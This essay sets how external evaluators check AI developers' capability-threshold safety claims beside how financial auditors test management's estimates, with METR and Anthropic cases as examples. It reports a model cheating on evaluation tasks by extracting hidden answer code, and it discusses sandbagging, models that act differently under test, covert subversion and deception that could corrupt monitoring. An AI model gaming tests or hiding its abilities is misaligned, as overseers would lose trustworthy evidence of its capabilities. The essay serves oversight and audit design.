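# Auditing AI safety claims that rest on the developer's own elicitation and estimates

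## What an outside evaluator takes from the developer

The companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without people. OpenAI, Anthropic and several competitors have policies that set a *capability threshold* for such abilities, the level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a further review. When a company (the *developer*) finishes a model, it typically publishes a *safety claim* that the model is below the threshold for a given ability, or that the risk from that ability is low.

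The developer has a stake in whether its model crosses a threshold, because a model that does costs more to release and may have to wait. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore check some of the developer's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or the company behind it. For both, the evaluator needs things that only the developer has, including the model itself if the developer has not released it yet. Financial auditors face a similar problem, because company accounts contain many figures that managers had to estimate, and the auditor has to judge them using records, methods and explanations that mostly come from the same managers.

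### From a model to a published conclusion

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's policy, the Preparedness Framework.

To let METR (2026) test the model, OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and to a second version labelled "railfree", presumably with its safeguards off. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

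A model on its own only turns input into output, so an evaluator who wants to know whether it can do a long task has to draw that ability out, which is called *elicitation*. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the main ingredients. The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model, made up of its prompts, tools, memory and retries. The *budget* is the limit on the turns, attempts, time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model may use on a task. METR used its own harness to run GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had also sent a guide to setting up Codex, the harness many OpenAI users work in.

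The tasks were mostly software problems. METR estimates how long a person needs for each one, usually from contractors who did the work. When it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explained that it fits a logistic curve relating the length of a task to the model's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. This length is the model's *time horizon*. A horizon of three hours means that the model has an even chance on tasks that take a person three hours, however fast the model works. A time horizon is one kind of *capability estimate*, which is a figure or judgment of what a model can do that someone infers from tests under particular elicitation.

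GPT-5.6 Sol made the inference very hard because it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in that harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these numbers as a robust measurement.

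METR still concluded that the model was below the Critical threshold, because the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared together suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's figures where its own measurement was inadequate. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post. METR understood that review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

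### Why a test score is an estimate

The gap between 11 hours and 270 is unusually wide, but every capability score involves some gap of this kind. An evaluator has to infer what a model can do from how often one configuration succeeded on a finite set of tasks.

Evaluation results depend partly on chance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that a model's answers vary between runs even when the randomness setting is zero. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

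The evaluator also takes the test setup from the developer. OpenAI notes that a harness that keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions may let a model finish a job it never completes in a simpler harness. On some cyber tests, performance was still rising at the largest budget anyone tried. *Under-elicitation* is testing that draws out less than a capable user could get from the model.

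A model may fail a task it can do because it refused, a file was missing, or the instructions were ambiguous. METR read through failed runs from an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only among the failures. The change was small compared with the confidence interval and did not alter the conclusion, but it might have for a model closer to a threshold.

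Successes can mislead too, when a model cheats or has seen the answers in training, but failures matter most for a claim of the form "below the threshold", because the claim is about an absence. A fair success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that this setup did not get the model to do it. Whether the failure is good evidence that the model cannot do the task depends on how hard the evaluator tried. OpenAI's standard for trying hard enough is the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use, with the result reported as a lower bound if performance is still improving. That seems right as a principle, though "credible" and "reasonably" leave much open to interpretation. Before 2025, the AI Security Institute admitted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it was a long way from claiming to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated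 actor could. Models have changed enormously since then, but it is still difficult to know where the ceiling is.

### Tools, data and judgment

An evaluator who accepts nothing from the developer except the model will usually run a worse test. The developer knows which prompts and tools suit its model, and an outsider without that knowledge is likely to under-elicit the model's abilities. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that limited access, limited information and limited time (sometimes less than a week) all make evaluators more likely to miss dangerous abilities. It is therefore more useful to ask what kind of dependence the evaluator has taken on than whether there is any.

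An evaluator who uses the developer's *tools* still makes the observation, and can check a doubtful harness by swapping in another to see whether the score changes. An evaluator who relies on the developer's *data* has a record of an observation the developer made, and somebody has to trace that record to its origin or reproduce it. Accepting the developer's *judgment* requires the most trust, because the developer has already weighed the evidence and reached a view. Rerunning a test will not settle whether that view is sound, so the evaluator has to examine the reasons for it and ask whether someone with no stake in the release would find them convincing.

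| What the developer may supply | Main dependence | How it could tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Data | The tested version may be weaker or more heavily guarded than the one in use, so the score describes a different system. |
| Harness | Tools | Without memory or retries, a capable model can fail long tasks. |
| Prompts | Tools | Unclear instructions lower the score, and prompts tuned on the test questions inflate it. |
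| Budget | Tools | A run that stops too early looks like inability. |
| Tasks | Tools | Broken tasks hold the score down, and tasks that leaked into the training data push it up. |
| Graders | Tools | A grader that accepts only one form of answer fails correct work, and one that checks only the final output can pass cheating. |
| Logs | Data | A partial set of logs can hide refusals, crashes or cheating behind an average. |
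| Staff judgments | Judgment | Employees may have spent little time with the model, or may know which answer would clear it for release. |
| The threshold and its interpretation | Judgment | A stricter reading of what counts as crossing the threshold keeps the model below it on the same evidence. |

The model version doesn't quite fit this scheme, because the evaluator tests the model directly but takes the developer's word for which model it is. Even testing the right checkpoint may not be enough. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt can change what the same model does in practice.

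OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex and sends them guidance on maximum elicitation. This is a sensible precaution against stripped-down tests that make the safety claim look stronger than it is. It also gives the developer a lot of influence over what counts as a strong attempt, and the developer's harness may not be the better one. In METR's preliminary comparison for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Codex did significantly worse than METR's own scaffold.

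An outside evaluator cannot observe some of what it needs to know, whatever its tools. METR addressed this with a set of written questions, an "assurance checklist" that it introduced with GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated among other things that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that there was no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed that these statements were true without verifying them, so its conclusion depends on them. The checklist is still more useful than no statement, because it commits the developer to something specific that could later turn out to be false. Some of the answers were closer to judgment than to data, for instance that there was "no particular reason"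 to expect the reasoning traces to be less monitorable than METR would assume. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest of their four proposed levels of audit as one where auditors take company representations largely at face value, and in January 2026 they placed the best current practice at that level.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the clearest case of dependence on judgment. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were by then saturated (models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart), so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as under 50%, so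 the survey could not distinguish an employee who put the chance at 1% from one who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, though one never answered the question directly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains no accusation of undue pressure, but METR had seen only summaries of the follow-ups, so it was relying on Anthropic's data about Anthropic's own judgment. METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It based its agreement mostly on external evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a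 risky field of science.

Thresholds involve judgment even when the developer is cautious. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI cautiously treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High without definitive evidence that it met this definition. A less cautious developer could have used the same test scores to announce that the model was below the threshold, because scores can't determine how much help counts as meaningful.

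### The comparison with an accounting estimate

The AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, defines an accounting estimate as a monetary amount whose measurement, under the applicable financial reporting framework, is subject to *estimation uncertainty*, an inherent lack of precision. A typical example is a bank's allowance for loans that borrowers will not repay. The defaults lie in the future, so the bank's managers estimate the amount using a method, data and assumptions they choose. ICAEW, a British body of accountants, adds that other amounts are uncertain because the information would take too long or cost too much to collect.

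In a capability estimate, too, the quantity can't be observed directly, the method involves subjective choices, and the party making those choices has a stake in the answer. Auditors call the resulting danger *management bias*, a lack of neutrality in preparing information that need not involve dishonesty. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, warns in *Audit Focus* that auditors themselves may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. AI evaluators face a similar danger in ordinary work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a large discrepancy may mean that the model they are testing is being served incorrectly. This is good advice, but it also means that evaluators see the developer's number before the real test begins.

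Several other terms come from auditing. *Professional skepticism* means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically, including evidence against the claim. An *independent estimate* is the evaluator's own figure or range, for comparison with the developer's. A *scope limitation* is a restriction that prevents the evaluator from getting evidence needed for a conclusion. *Assurance* is the justified confidence that the check adds. Auditors call it "reasonable" when it is high and "limited" when it is lower.

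But AI evaluation differs from accounting in some important ways. A company makes its accounting estimates under a reporting framework that somebody else wrote, and AI evaluation has no settled equivalent. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST, the American standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guidance of July 2026 deals mainly with simpler automated tests and excludes the interpretation of results. The developer usually writes the threshold as well. Two competent evaluators could therefore report very different figures for the same model without either breaking a rule.

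Another difference is that a model, unlike a loan, may pick up cues that it is being tested and act differently. In the worst case, it may deliberately underperform, which is called *sandbagging*. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but the model may recognise the test without mentioning it.

Finally, the bank will learn how many borrowers defaulted, and next year's auditor can compare the old loan-loss allowance with the outcome. A mistaken claim about a model's capabilities may never come to light this way. Perhaps nobody tries to use the model for X, or those who do keep quiet about it, or the developer replaces the model within a few months and people stop studying the old one. Public deployment does provide some evidence after the fact, which METR used for Opus 4.6. It provides much less when the developer runs the model only internally, or when users have strong reasons to hide the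 ability in question, as with weapons-making.

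## How financial auditors test an estimate that management made

An auditor has to sign a bank's accounts for the year long before the bank knows how many of its borrowers will default, so the auditor has to judge management's estimate. Two standards set out how to do this. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued ISA 540 (Revised) in 2018 for international use. Its full text appears in AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019), the version that the Philippines adopted. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2501*, which the PCAOB, the American regulator, also adopted in 2018.

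Both standards give the auditor the same three approaches. The auditor can test how management made the estimate, make an independent estimate and compare it with management's, or look at what happened afterwards. ISA 540 allows the auditor to combine these approaches or use a different one for each assumption behind a single figure.

The auditor tests whether the estimate is *reasonable* under the reporting framework, not whether it matches the true value, which nobody can observe at the time. An estimate is reasonable if management chose its method, assumptions and data appropriately, picked a defensible figure from the possible ones, and told readers how uncertain that figure is.

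### A goodwill estimate

When one company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the excess as *goodwill*. Each year it has to check that the business is still worth at least the amount in the accounts (the *carrying amount*), and report a loss if it isn't. The business has no quoted market price, so managers usually estimate its value from the cash they expect it to produce.

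Suppose that a division has a carrying amount of $700 million, including goodwill. Its managers expect $50 million of cash next year and growth of 2% a year after that, forever. They discount future cash at 9% a year, because investors want compensation for waiting and for risk. The value of a steadily growing stream of cash is next year's amount divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate:

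value = 50 / (0.09 − 0.02) = $714 million

The division appears to be worth $14 million more than its carrying amount, so the company reports no loss.

Auditors plan their work around *materiality*, the size of error that could change the decisions of someone reading the accounts. Suppose it is $10 million here, which is 5% of the whole company's pre-tax profit of $200 million. Raising the discount rate from 9% to just 9.1% lowers the value by $10 million. At 9.5% the value is $667 million, and the company has to report a loss of $33 million, more than three times materiality. The growth rate affects the value just as much, as the figures below show (in millions of dollars).

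| Discount rate | Growth of 1.5% | Growth of 2% | Growth of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 714 | 769 | 833 |
| 9% | 667 | 714 | 769 |
| 9.5% | 625 | 667 | 714 |

Three of the nine combinations produce a loss. The arithmetic is correct in all nine, so checking it can't show whether 9% or 9.5% is the better rate. That depends on how risky the division is and which other companies resemble it, and competent people will disagree about both.

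A goodwill test has much the same form as a claim that a model is below a capability threshold. In both, an estimate falls on the convenient side of a line, and a party will be worse off if the estimate moves to the other side.

### Testing how management made the estimate

An auditor who takes this approach examines the managers' method, data and assumptions. The auditor checks whether the method suits the estimate, whether the managers changed it since last year without a good reason, and whether they did the calculations correctly. If the managers tried several methods and got very different answers, the auditor has to find out why they chose the one they used.

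AS 2501 requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of data that the company produced, or the company's controls over both, and to consider whether the data are detailed enough for the purpose. The standards treat data and assumptions differently. Under ISA 540, *data* are information that someone can observe directly or obtain from an outside party, and figures derived from it by a well-established technique. Information that requires more interpretation is an assumption. In the goodwill example, last year's cash receipts are data, but the 2% growth rate is an assumption, even if the managers derived it from a spreadsheet of receipts.

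The auditor then identifies the *significant* assumptions. The PCAOB's examples are assumptions where a minor change has a large effect on the estimate, or that are open to manipulation or bias, involve unobservable data, or depend on the company's intentions. The discount rate fits at least the first three descriptions. AS 2501 requires the auditor to assess the significant assumptions individually and in combination, and to compare them with market information, past experience and the company's own plans. If the managers forecast steady growth while planning to close one of the division's two factories, for instance, the forecast conflicts with the plan even though each document looks fine by itself. When an assumption depends on the company's intentions, the auditor considers whether the company has carried out its stated plans before and whether it can afford this one.

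Finally, the auditor checks whether the managers understood the uncertainty in their own figure. The managers might show this with a sensitivity analysis like the table above. If they haven't done enough to understand the uncertainty, the auditor asks them to do more.

ISA 540 describes testing management's process as suitable when last year's estimates suggest that the process works, when the reporting framework prescribes the method, or when the estimate comes from routine processing or a large number of similar small items. The approach would suit a bank's allowance for 200,000 credit-card balances better than the goodwill of a single division, which depends heavily on one or two large judgments. But an auditor may also test the process simply because neither of the other approaches is practical, which is probably common with hard estimates.

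The main weakness is that the auditor starts from the managers' model and sees mostly what they put in it. An auditor could confirm that the $50 million matches the approved budget, that the 9% follows from the stated formula and that the division is right, without noticing that a competitor has just halved its prices. The standards require a comparison with outside conditions, so an auditor who misses the competitor hasn't fully met them. But an auditor using this approach can easily end up checking only the arithmetic.

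### Making an independent estimate

The auditor can instead work out their own figure or range and compare it with management's. Under ISA 540, the auditor can do this by using a different model, putting different assumptions into management's model, hiring a specialist, or looking at comparable transactions. The auditor may also estimate only the doubtful part, such as the discount rate.

Auditors have good reason to develop their own estimate when last year's estimates proved inaccurate, when the company's controls are weak, when later events seem to contradict management's figure, or when other suitable assumptions or data are available. They must do so, as far as practicable, if management hasn't dealt adequately with the uncertainty even after they ask. They should also consider whether developing an estimate would compromise their independence, since ethical rules may prohibit auditors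 from taking over management's responsibilities.

An independent estimate is often only partly independent. Under AS 2501, an auditor who reuses the company's data, assumptions or methods has to test them just as in the first approach. In the goodwill example, an auditor who accepts the $50 million forecast and applies a separately researched discount rate has checked only the rate independently. If the forecast is 20% too high, the company's value and the auditor's will both be 20% too high, so their agreement is not evidence that the forecast is right.

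An auditor's range may include only amounts that the auditor considers reasonable and can support with evidence, though the auditor needn't support each amount separately and will usually concentrate on the two ends. Suppose the auditor finds every combination in the table defensible. The range then runs from $625 million to $833 million, about 21 times as wide as materiality. The managers' $714 million falls inside it, so the auditor has no grounds to call that estimate misstated. But the low end of the range would mean a loss of $75 million. The comparison therefore rules out some extreme amounts but doesn't settle whether the company should have reported a loss.

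The IAASB's standard on estimates, ISA 540, allows an auditor to conclude that a range several times materiality is appropriate, which is more likely in industries such as banking and insurance. It then becomes more important for the auditor to assess what the company tells readers about the uncertainty. This is sensible, because narrowing the range without further evidence would create false precision. But it means the auditor is vouching for the company's description of the uncertainty rather than for the number itself.

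### Using what happened afterwards

Occasionally the actual amount becomes known before the auditor has to sign the audit report. If a company pays staff bonuses a few weeks after year-end, the auditor can compare the payments with the estimate and needs little else. If it sells its whole inventory of a discontinued product, the sale can show what that inventory was worth. When this kind of evidence is available, it is usually better than any amount of modelling.

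The auditor still has to ask whether the later event reflects conditions on the date of the estimate. If a buyer paid $640 million for the division a month after year-end, the managers' estimate of $714 million would look much too high. But if the division had lost its largest customer during that month, the sale price would be much weaker evidence of its value at year-end. AS 2501 warns that such changes become more likely as time passes.

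Many estimates, including most of those for loan losses and goodwill, can't be checked against actual events for years. ISA 540 also requires auditors to review how previous estimates turned out, as a guide to where this year's might go wrong. The review isn't meant to fault past judgments that were appropriate given the information available at the time. A past estimate may also have been right through luck, so one good outcome seems to be only weak evidence that the method was sound.

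### Estimates that nobody can make precise

All three approaches can fail on the same estimate. The managers' process may rest on an assumption nobody can observe, the auditor's own range may be far wider than materiality, and the outcome may be ten years away. *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates* (Christensen, Glover and Wood, 2012) examines this situation. A *fair value* is roughly the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale, and for assets that rarely trade, it has to be estimated with a model.

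Christensen and colleagues asked whether standard setters and regulators were demanding more assurance on such estimates than auditors could give. The remedies they discussed included changes to financial reporting as well as to auditing. The reporting changes matter because even a diligent auditor could not narrow the $208 million range in the goodwill example to $10 million, so if readers need to know about the range, the company has to report it.

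The revised ISA 540, which came out six years later, partly addresses the problem. It covers cases where the uncertainty may be so high that nobody can make a reasonable estimate, in which case the reporting framework may not allow the company to put a figure in its accounts. An estimate that took up a lot of the auditor's attention because of its uncertainty may become a *key audit matter*, which the auditor describes in the published report. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to consider what that means for the opinion. These provisions help auditors be honest about extreme uncertainty, but they don't remove the uncertainty or the pressure from a client that wants a clean opinion.

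### What auditors do in practice

The standards give auditors three approaches, but in practice auditors mostly choose to audit the details of management's estimate. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit complex estimates and what goes wrong, and found that they overwhelmingly chose this approach. The steps they described and the language they used suggested that they verified management's assertions one by one and seldom analysed the estimate critically as a whole.

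Auditors describe problems in their own work that are consistent with this. They say audit teams failed to notice when an estimate conflicted with other information inside the company or with conditions outside it. Teams also relied too much on valuation specialists to identify, evaluate and challenge the critical assumptions.

Griffith and colleagues didn't put this down to laziness or bad faith. They identified two root causes in the way the profession works:

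- Auditing standards and firms' own policies emphasised verifying management's model.
- Firms divided the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists.

Griffith and colleagues used institutional theory, which studies how organisations come to treat certain practices as proper, to explain how these arrangements arose. Checking items one by one is a legitimate way to audit an account without much uncertainty, such as a cash balance. Firms extended the same procedures to complex estimates, where the procedures are probably less effective. Regulators' inspection methods then reinforced the habit, and firms were reluctant to abandon it without a clearly better alternative. Griffith and colleagues concluded that these conventions defeat auditors' good-faith attempts at skepticism, and expected the problems to persist.

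These interviews are better evidence of why auditors behave as they do than of how often a bad estimate passes an audit. The auditors had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own work, but interviews with 24 people can't establish a rate, and they took place before either of the current standards existed.

Cannon and Bedard (2017), in *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements*, collected evidence about particular audits, from the first risk assessment to any change in the accounts. Auditors assessed risk as higher where uncertainty was higher, and their assessments predicted the problems that came up during the work. Procedures that valuation specialists carried out were the most productive at finding problems.

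Auditors were more likely to discuss an adjustment with the client if they had found problems, or if they were still concerned about the uncertainty after testing, but the client seldom changed the accounts. Only better supporting evidence and a wider range of problems explained the adjustments that reduced income. Most of the estimates may have been good enough, or uncertainty may make management's number hard to challenge, because an auditor who merely doubts a figure has nothing firm to replace it with. The goodwill range suggests that uncertainty does have this effect, though Cannon and Bedard's results don't establish how large it is.

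One of the two studies about specialists finds that auditors rely on them too much, while the other finds that specialists catch the most problems. Both could be right. A specialist may be skilled at spotting a strange discount rate but know nothing about the factory closure that the auditor read about in the board minutes. If neither of them sees the whole estimate, nobody notices that the two facts conflict.

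### Have the new standards helped?

The PCAOB created the American auditing standard AS 2501 partly because inspectors had kept finding the same deficiencies in audits of estimates for years (SEC, 2019). AS 2501 replaced three older standards, but it still allows an auditor to rely entirely on testing the company's process for making the estimate.

*Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* predicted that the PCAOB's amendments would change little, because they would not make specialists more responsible for outcomes or require auditors to learn valuation, and because no standard can remove the uncertainty in a fair value. Early evidence was roughly consistent with this. According to the accounting firm Smolin, about 33% of the audit firms that the PCAOB surveyed for a December 2022 report said the new requirements had improved practice. Other firms reported limited effects,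 with no significant change in fees or hours. Audit firms are not neutral judges of their own improvement, and if they had begun to challenge estimates much more seriously, their hours would probably have risen.

In reports from 2022 to 2025, PCAOB inspectors continued to criticise auditors for not sufficiently assessing the evidence that management gave them about estimates. A deficiency means that the auditor did not have enough evidence for the opinion, and the estimate itself may have been fine. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so their findings don't show how often audits in general fail. The findings do show that the weakness Griffith and colleagues described persisted after the standards in force when they wrote were replaced.

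In March 2026, the IAASB opened a public consultation on how well its revised standard, ISA 540, has worked, according to Acts Online's *IAASB Launches Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026). The IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) includes questions for accounting firms, regulators, academics and others.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The most important lesson for AI evaluators is that confirming a developer's calculation doesn't show that the method was right. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 24 of 200 hacking tasks. An evaluator could read all 200 logs, recount the successes, rerun the developer's harness and get the same 12%. These checks are worth doing because they would expose a miscount or an invented result, but they wouldn't show whether the model would have solved 50 tasks with a larger budget, or whether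 the tasks were closely related to the attacks that the threshold describes.

One assumption can dominate an estimate. For example, METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so someone who checked only the arithmetic could have approved the lowest figure or the highest.

AI evaluators may be even more tempted than auditors to stop at verification, because they often come from software engineering and benchmark research, where people rightly value reproducible results. But a test that allows the model too few attempts will produce the same low score every time. If evaluators treat reproducing a score as the main check on a safety claim, they are using a good procedure where it doesn't work, much as audit firms did.

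AI also mostly lacks the conditions that make testing the process suitable under ISA 540. No outside framework prescribes the method, developers have only a short record of past capability estimates, and the estimates depend on a few large judgments. By these criteria, evaluators should usually make their own estimate. They often lack the time or access to do so, and testing the developer's process may then be the best they can do. If so, they should at least check what the developer included and look for what it left out.

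As well as testing the estimate, auditors must obtain written statements from management that its methods, data and significant assumptions are appropriate. METR's assurance checklist resembles these statements, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers in place of some of the testing an auditor would do.

Splitting the expertise between specialists is also likely to cause trouble. A biologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would help a novice, and an engineer can judge whether the harness let the model give its best advice. Each might assume that the other has checked the connection between the score and the threshold, so somebody on the team needs to be responsible for the whole estimate.

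AI evaluators have an advantage over auditors because rerunning a test can disprove a developer's claim. An auditor who recalculates the division's value at a rate of 9.5% has a second opinion, but the recalculation doesn't show which rate is right. An evaluator with enough access can double the budget and rerun the test, and if the model legitimately completes a task it had failed, the claim that it was unable to do so is false.

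## Agreeing the claim, the access and the right to publish

Rerunning a test can disprove a developer's claim only if the claim is specific enough to be wrong. The evaluator also needs enough access to run the test and permission to publish the result. All three are much easier to negotiate before testing, when neither side knows whom the result will favour.

### Rewriting the claim so that evidence could refute it

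Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, as METR quotes it, claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research and development in key domains. This claim would be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't define "very close" or specify who is running the model and how much they can spend. If an evaluator showed the model doing a month of research unaided, Anthropic could reply that one project isn't full automation.

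Here is a version that evidence could refute, with numbers invented for illustration:

> As of March 1, 2026, the released checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, running without safeguards, would complete fewer than 20% of the tasks that Anthropic gave its entry-level AI researchers in the previous quarter. An engineer who has used the model for at least a month sets it up in Anthropic's best internal harness, and each task has a computing budget of up to $2,000. A task is complete if a senior researcher who doesn't know who did the work would accept it.

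The claim is about a named checkpoint because developers have many models at once, including internal research models and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit is right about the most visible or best-behaved system but misses a riskier one. For automated research, the riskiest version may be one that only the developer's staff can use, so the evaluator might want a separate claim about it.

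The user and the budget named in the claim determine how hard the evaluator has to try. If the claim leaves them out, nobody can tell whether a low score came from a fair test, and a developer who dislikes a high score can object that no real user would spend so much. The user matters even more in biology, because a model that teaches a virologist nothing may still help a novice.

The threshold is probably the hardest part to choose. METR objected to Anthropic's original claim because AI could speed up research dramatically, and create the same dangers, without automating all of it. For instance, models might run and analyse every experiment while people chose only the overall direction. Somebody therefore has to argue that the chosen threshold, such as 20%, is low enough to give warning of such a speed-up.

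The date limits how long the claim stays current. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November but covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. A developer can build a much stronger model in less time than the gap between those dates.

The two sides should also agree beforehand which results would count against the claim and which would be inconclusive. Suppose the claim is that the model succeeds on less than 20% of tasks, and the evaluator tests a random sample of 100. If the true success rate were exactly 20%, chance alone would produce 28 or more successes about 3% of the time and 13 or fewer about 5% of the time. In this setup, 28 successes would be good evidence against the claim and 13 would be good evidence for it, but 18 would be inconclusive. Without a prior agreement, a developer who sees 18 will be tempted to announce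 that the model is below 20%.

A precise claim is easier to test but covers less. A hundred of Anthropic's research tasks can't show that the risk of catastrophe is low in every field of science. METR handled this by picking out five claims from the Risk Report and rating each separately. It could then agree that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation while remaining uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low.

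Some recent claims are fairly testable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims about OpenAI's models that the evaluator Apollo Research has agreed to assess. One is that models have not attempted "subversion" (covertly working against their developer's intentions) during internal use. A single clear attempt would refute it. Another is that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion. That claim needs a definition of "strong" that both sides accept, because otherwise a weak test would seem to confirm it.

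### Choosing what to check

The evaluator next has to decide how to test the claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes three functions that an outside assessment can serve:

- *Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its whole argument.
- *Robustness* means testing the claim with methods that the evaluator chooses.
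- *Supplementation* means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

Rerunning the developer's tests can expose coding errors, biased scoring, or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. To do this, the evaluator needs a near-identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which the developer may not want to share. By reviewing the methods, the evaluator might find that a test of weapons-making ability really measures knowledge of ordinary microbiology, but they won't catch a bug that appears only when the test runs. If the evaluator reviews the whole argument, they can look for unstated assumptions and for conclusions that the data don't support.

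The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a threshold, and that models near or past one might also need robustness testing. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but the judgment that a model is far from the threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests under-elicited the model, it will appear far from the threshold and get the lighter check. An evaluator should therefore run at least a few tests of their own before agreeing to do only targeted confirmation.

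Supplementation can improve a developer's safety work, but it isn't a check on a claim. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, to monitor and debug training runs. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some results, but readers shouldn't treat them as an outside assessment of whether a model is safe.

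Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws a different distinction in a post on the forum LessWrong, between evaluators who *generate facts*, for instance by measuring a model's hacking ability, and those who *analyse evidence* that mostly comes from the developer. Buck thinks these tasks need different skills, sees little benefit in one organisation doing both, and criticises Brundage and colleagues for conflating them. That seems right for security testing, where someone who breaks into a network need not write the overall risk assessment. It is less convincing for capability claims, because the weak point in a developer's argument is often how it ran the test, and someone who has never run such tests may not notice.

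Buck also asks whether a report's conclusion depends on facts the report leaves out. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but doesn't mean it as an insult. For example, an evaluator may see confidential data and tell the public only that things look fine, or may keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment as well as its honesty, so the evaluator and developer should agree early on how much of the evidence to publish.

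They should also decide what the evaluator will do if the developer withholds something. If the evaluator makes a best guess, a developer with bad evidence gains by hiding it, but insiders may dismiss a report that assumes the worst. Buck cites AI Lab Watch, which scored Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result. When the claim is that a model is below a threshold, the evaluator can often avoid both problems by reporting that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, which doesn't imply that the model is dangerous.

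### Levels of assurance and levels of access

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an evaluator can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Typical time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the evaluator could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Remote access to several versions of the model, its chain of thought and some internal information. | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment. |
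| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, and interviews with staff in several departments. | The evaluator reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release rules. | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud. |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision. | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties. |
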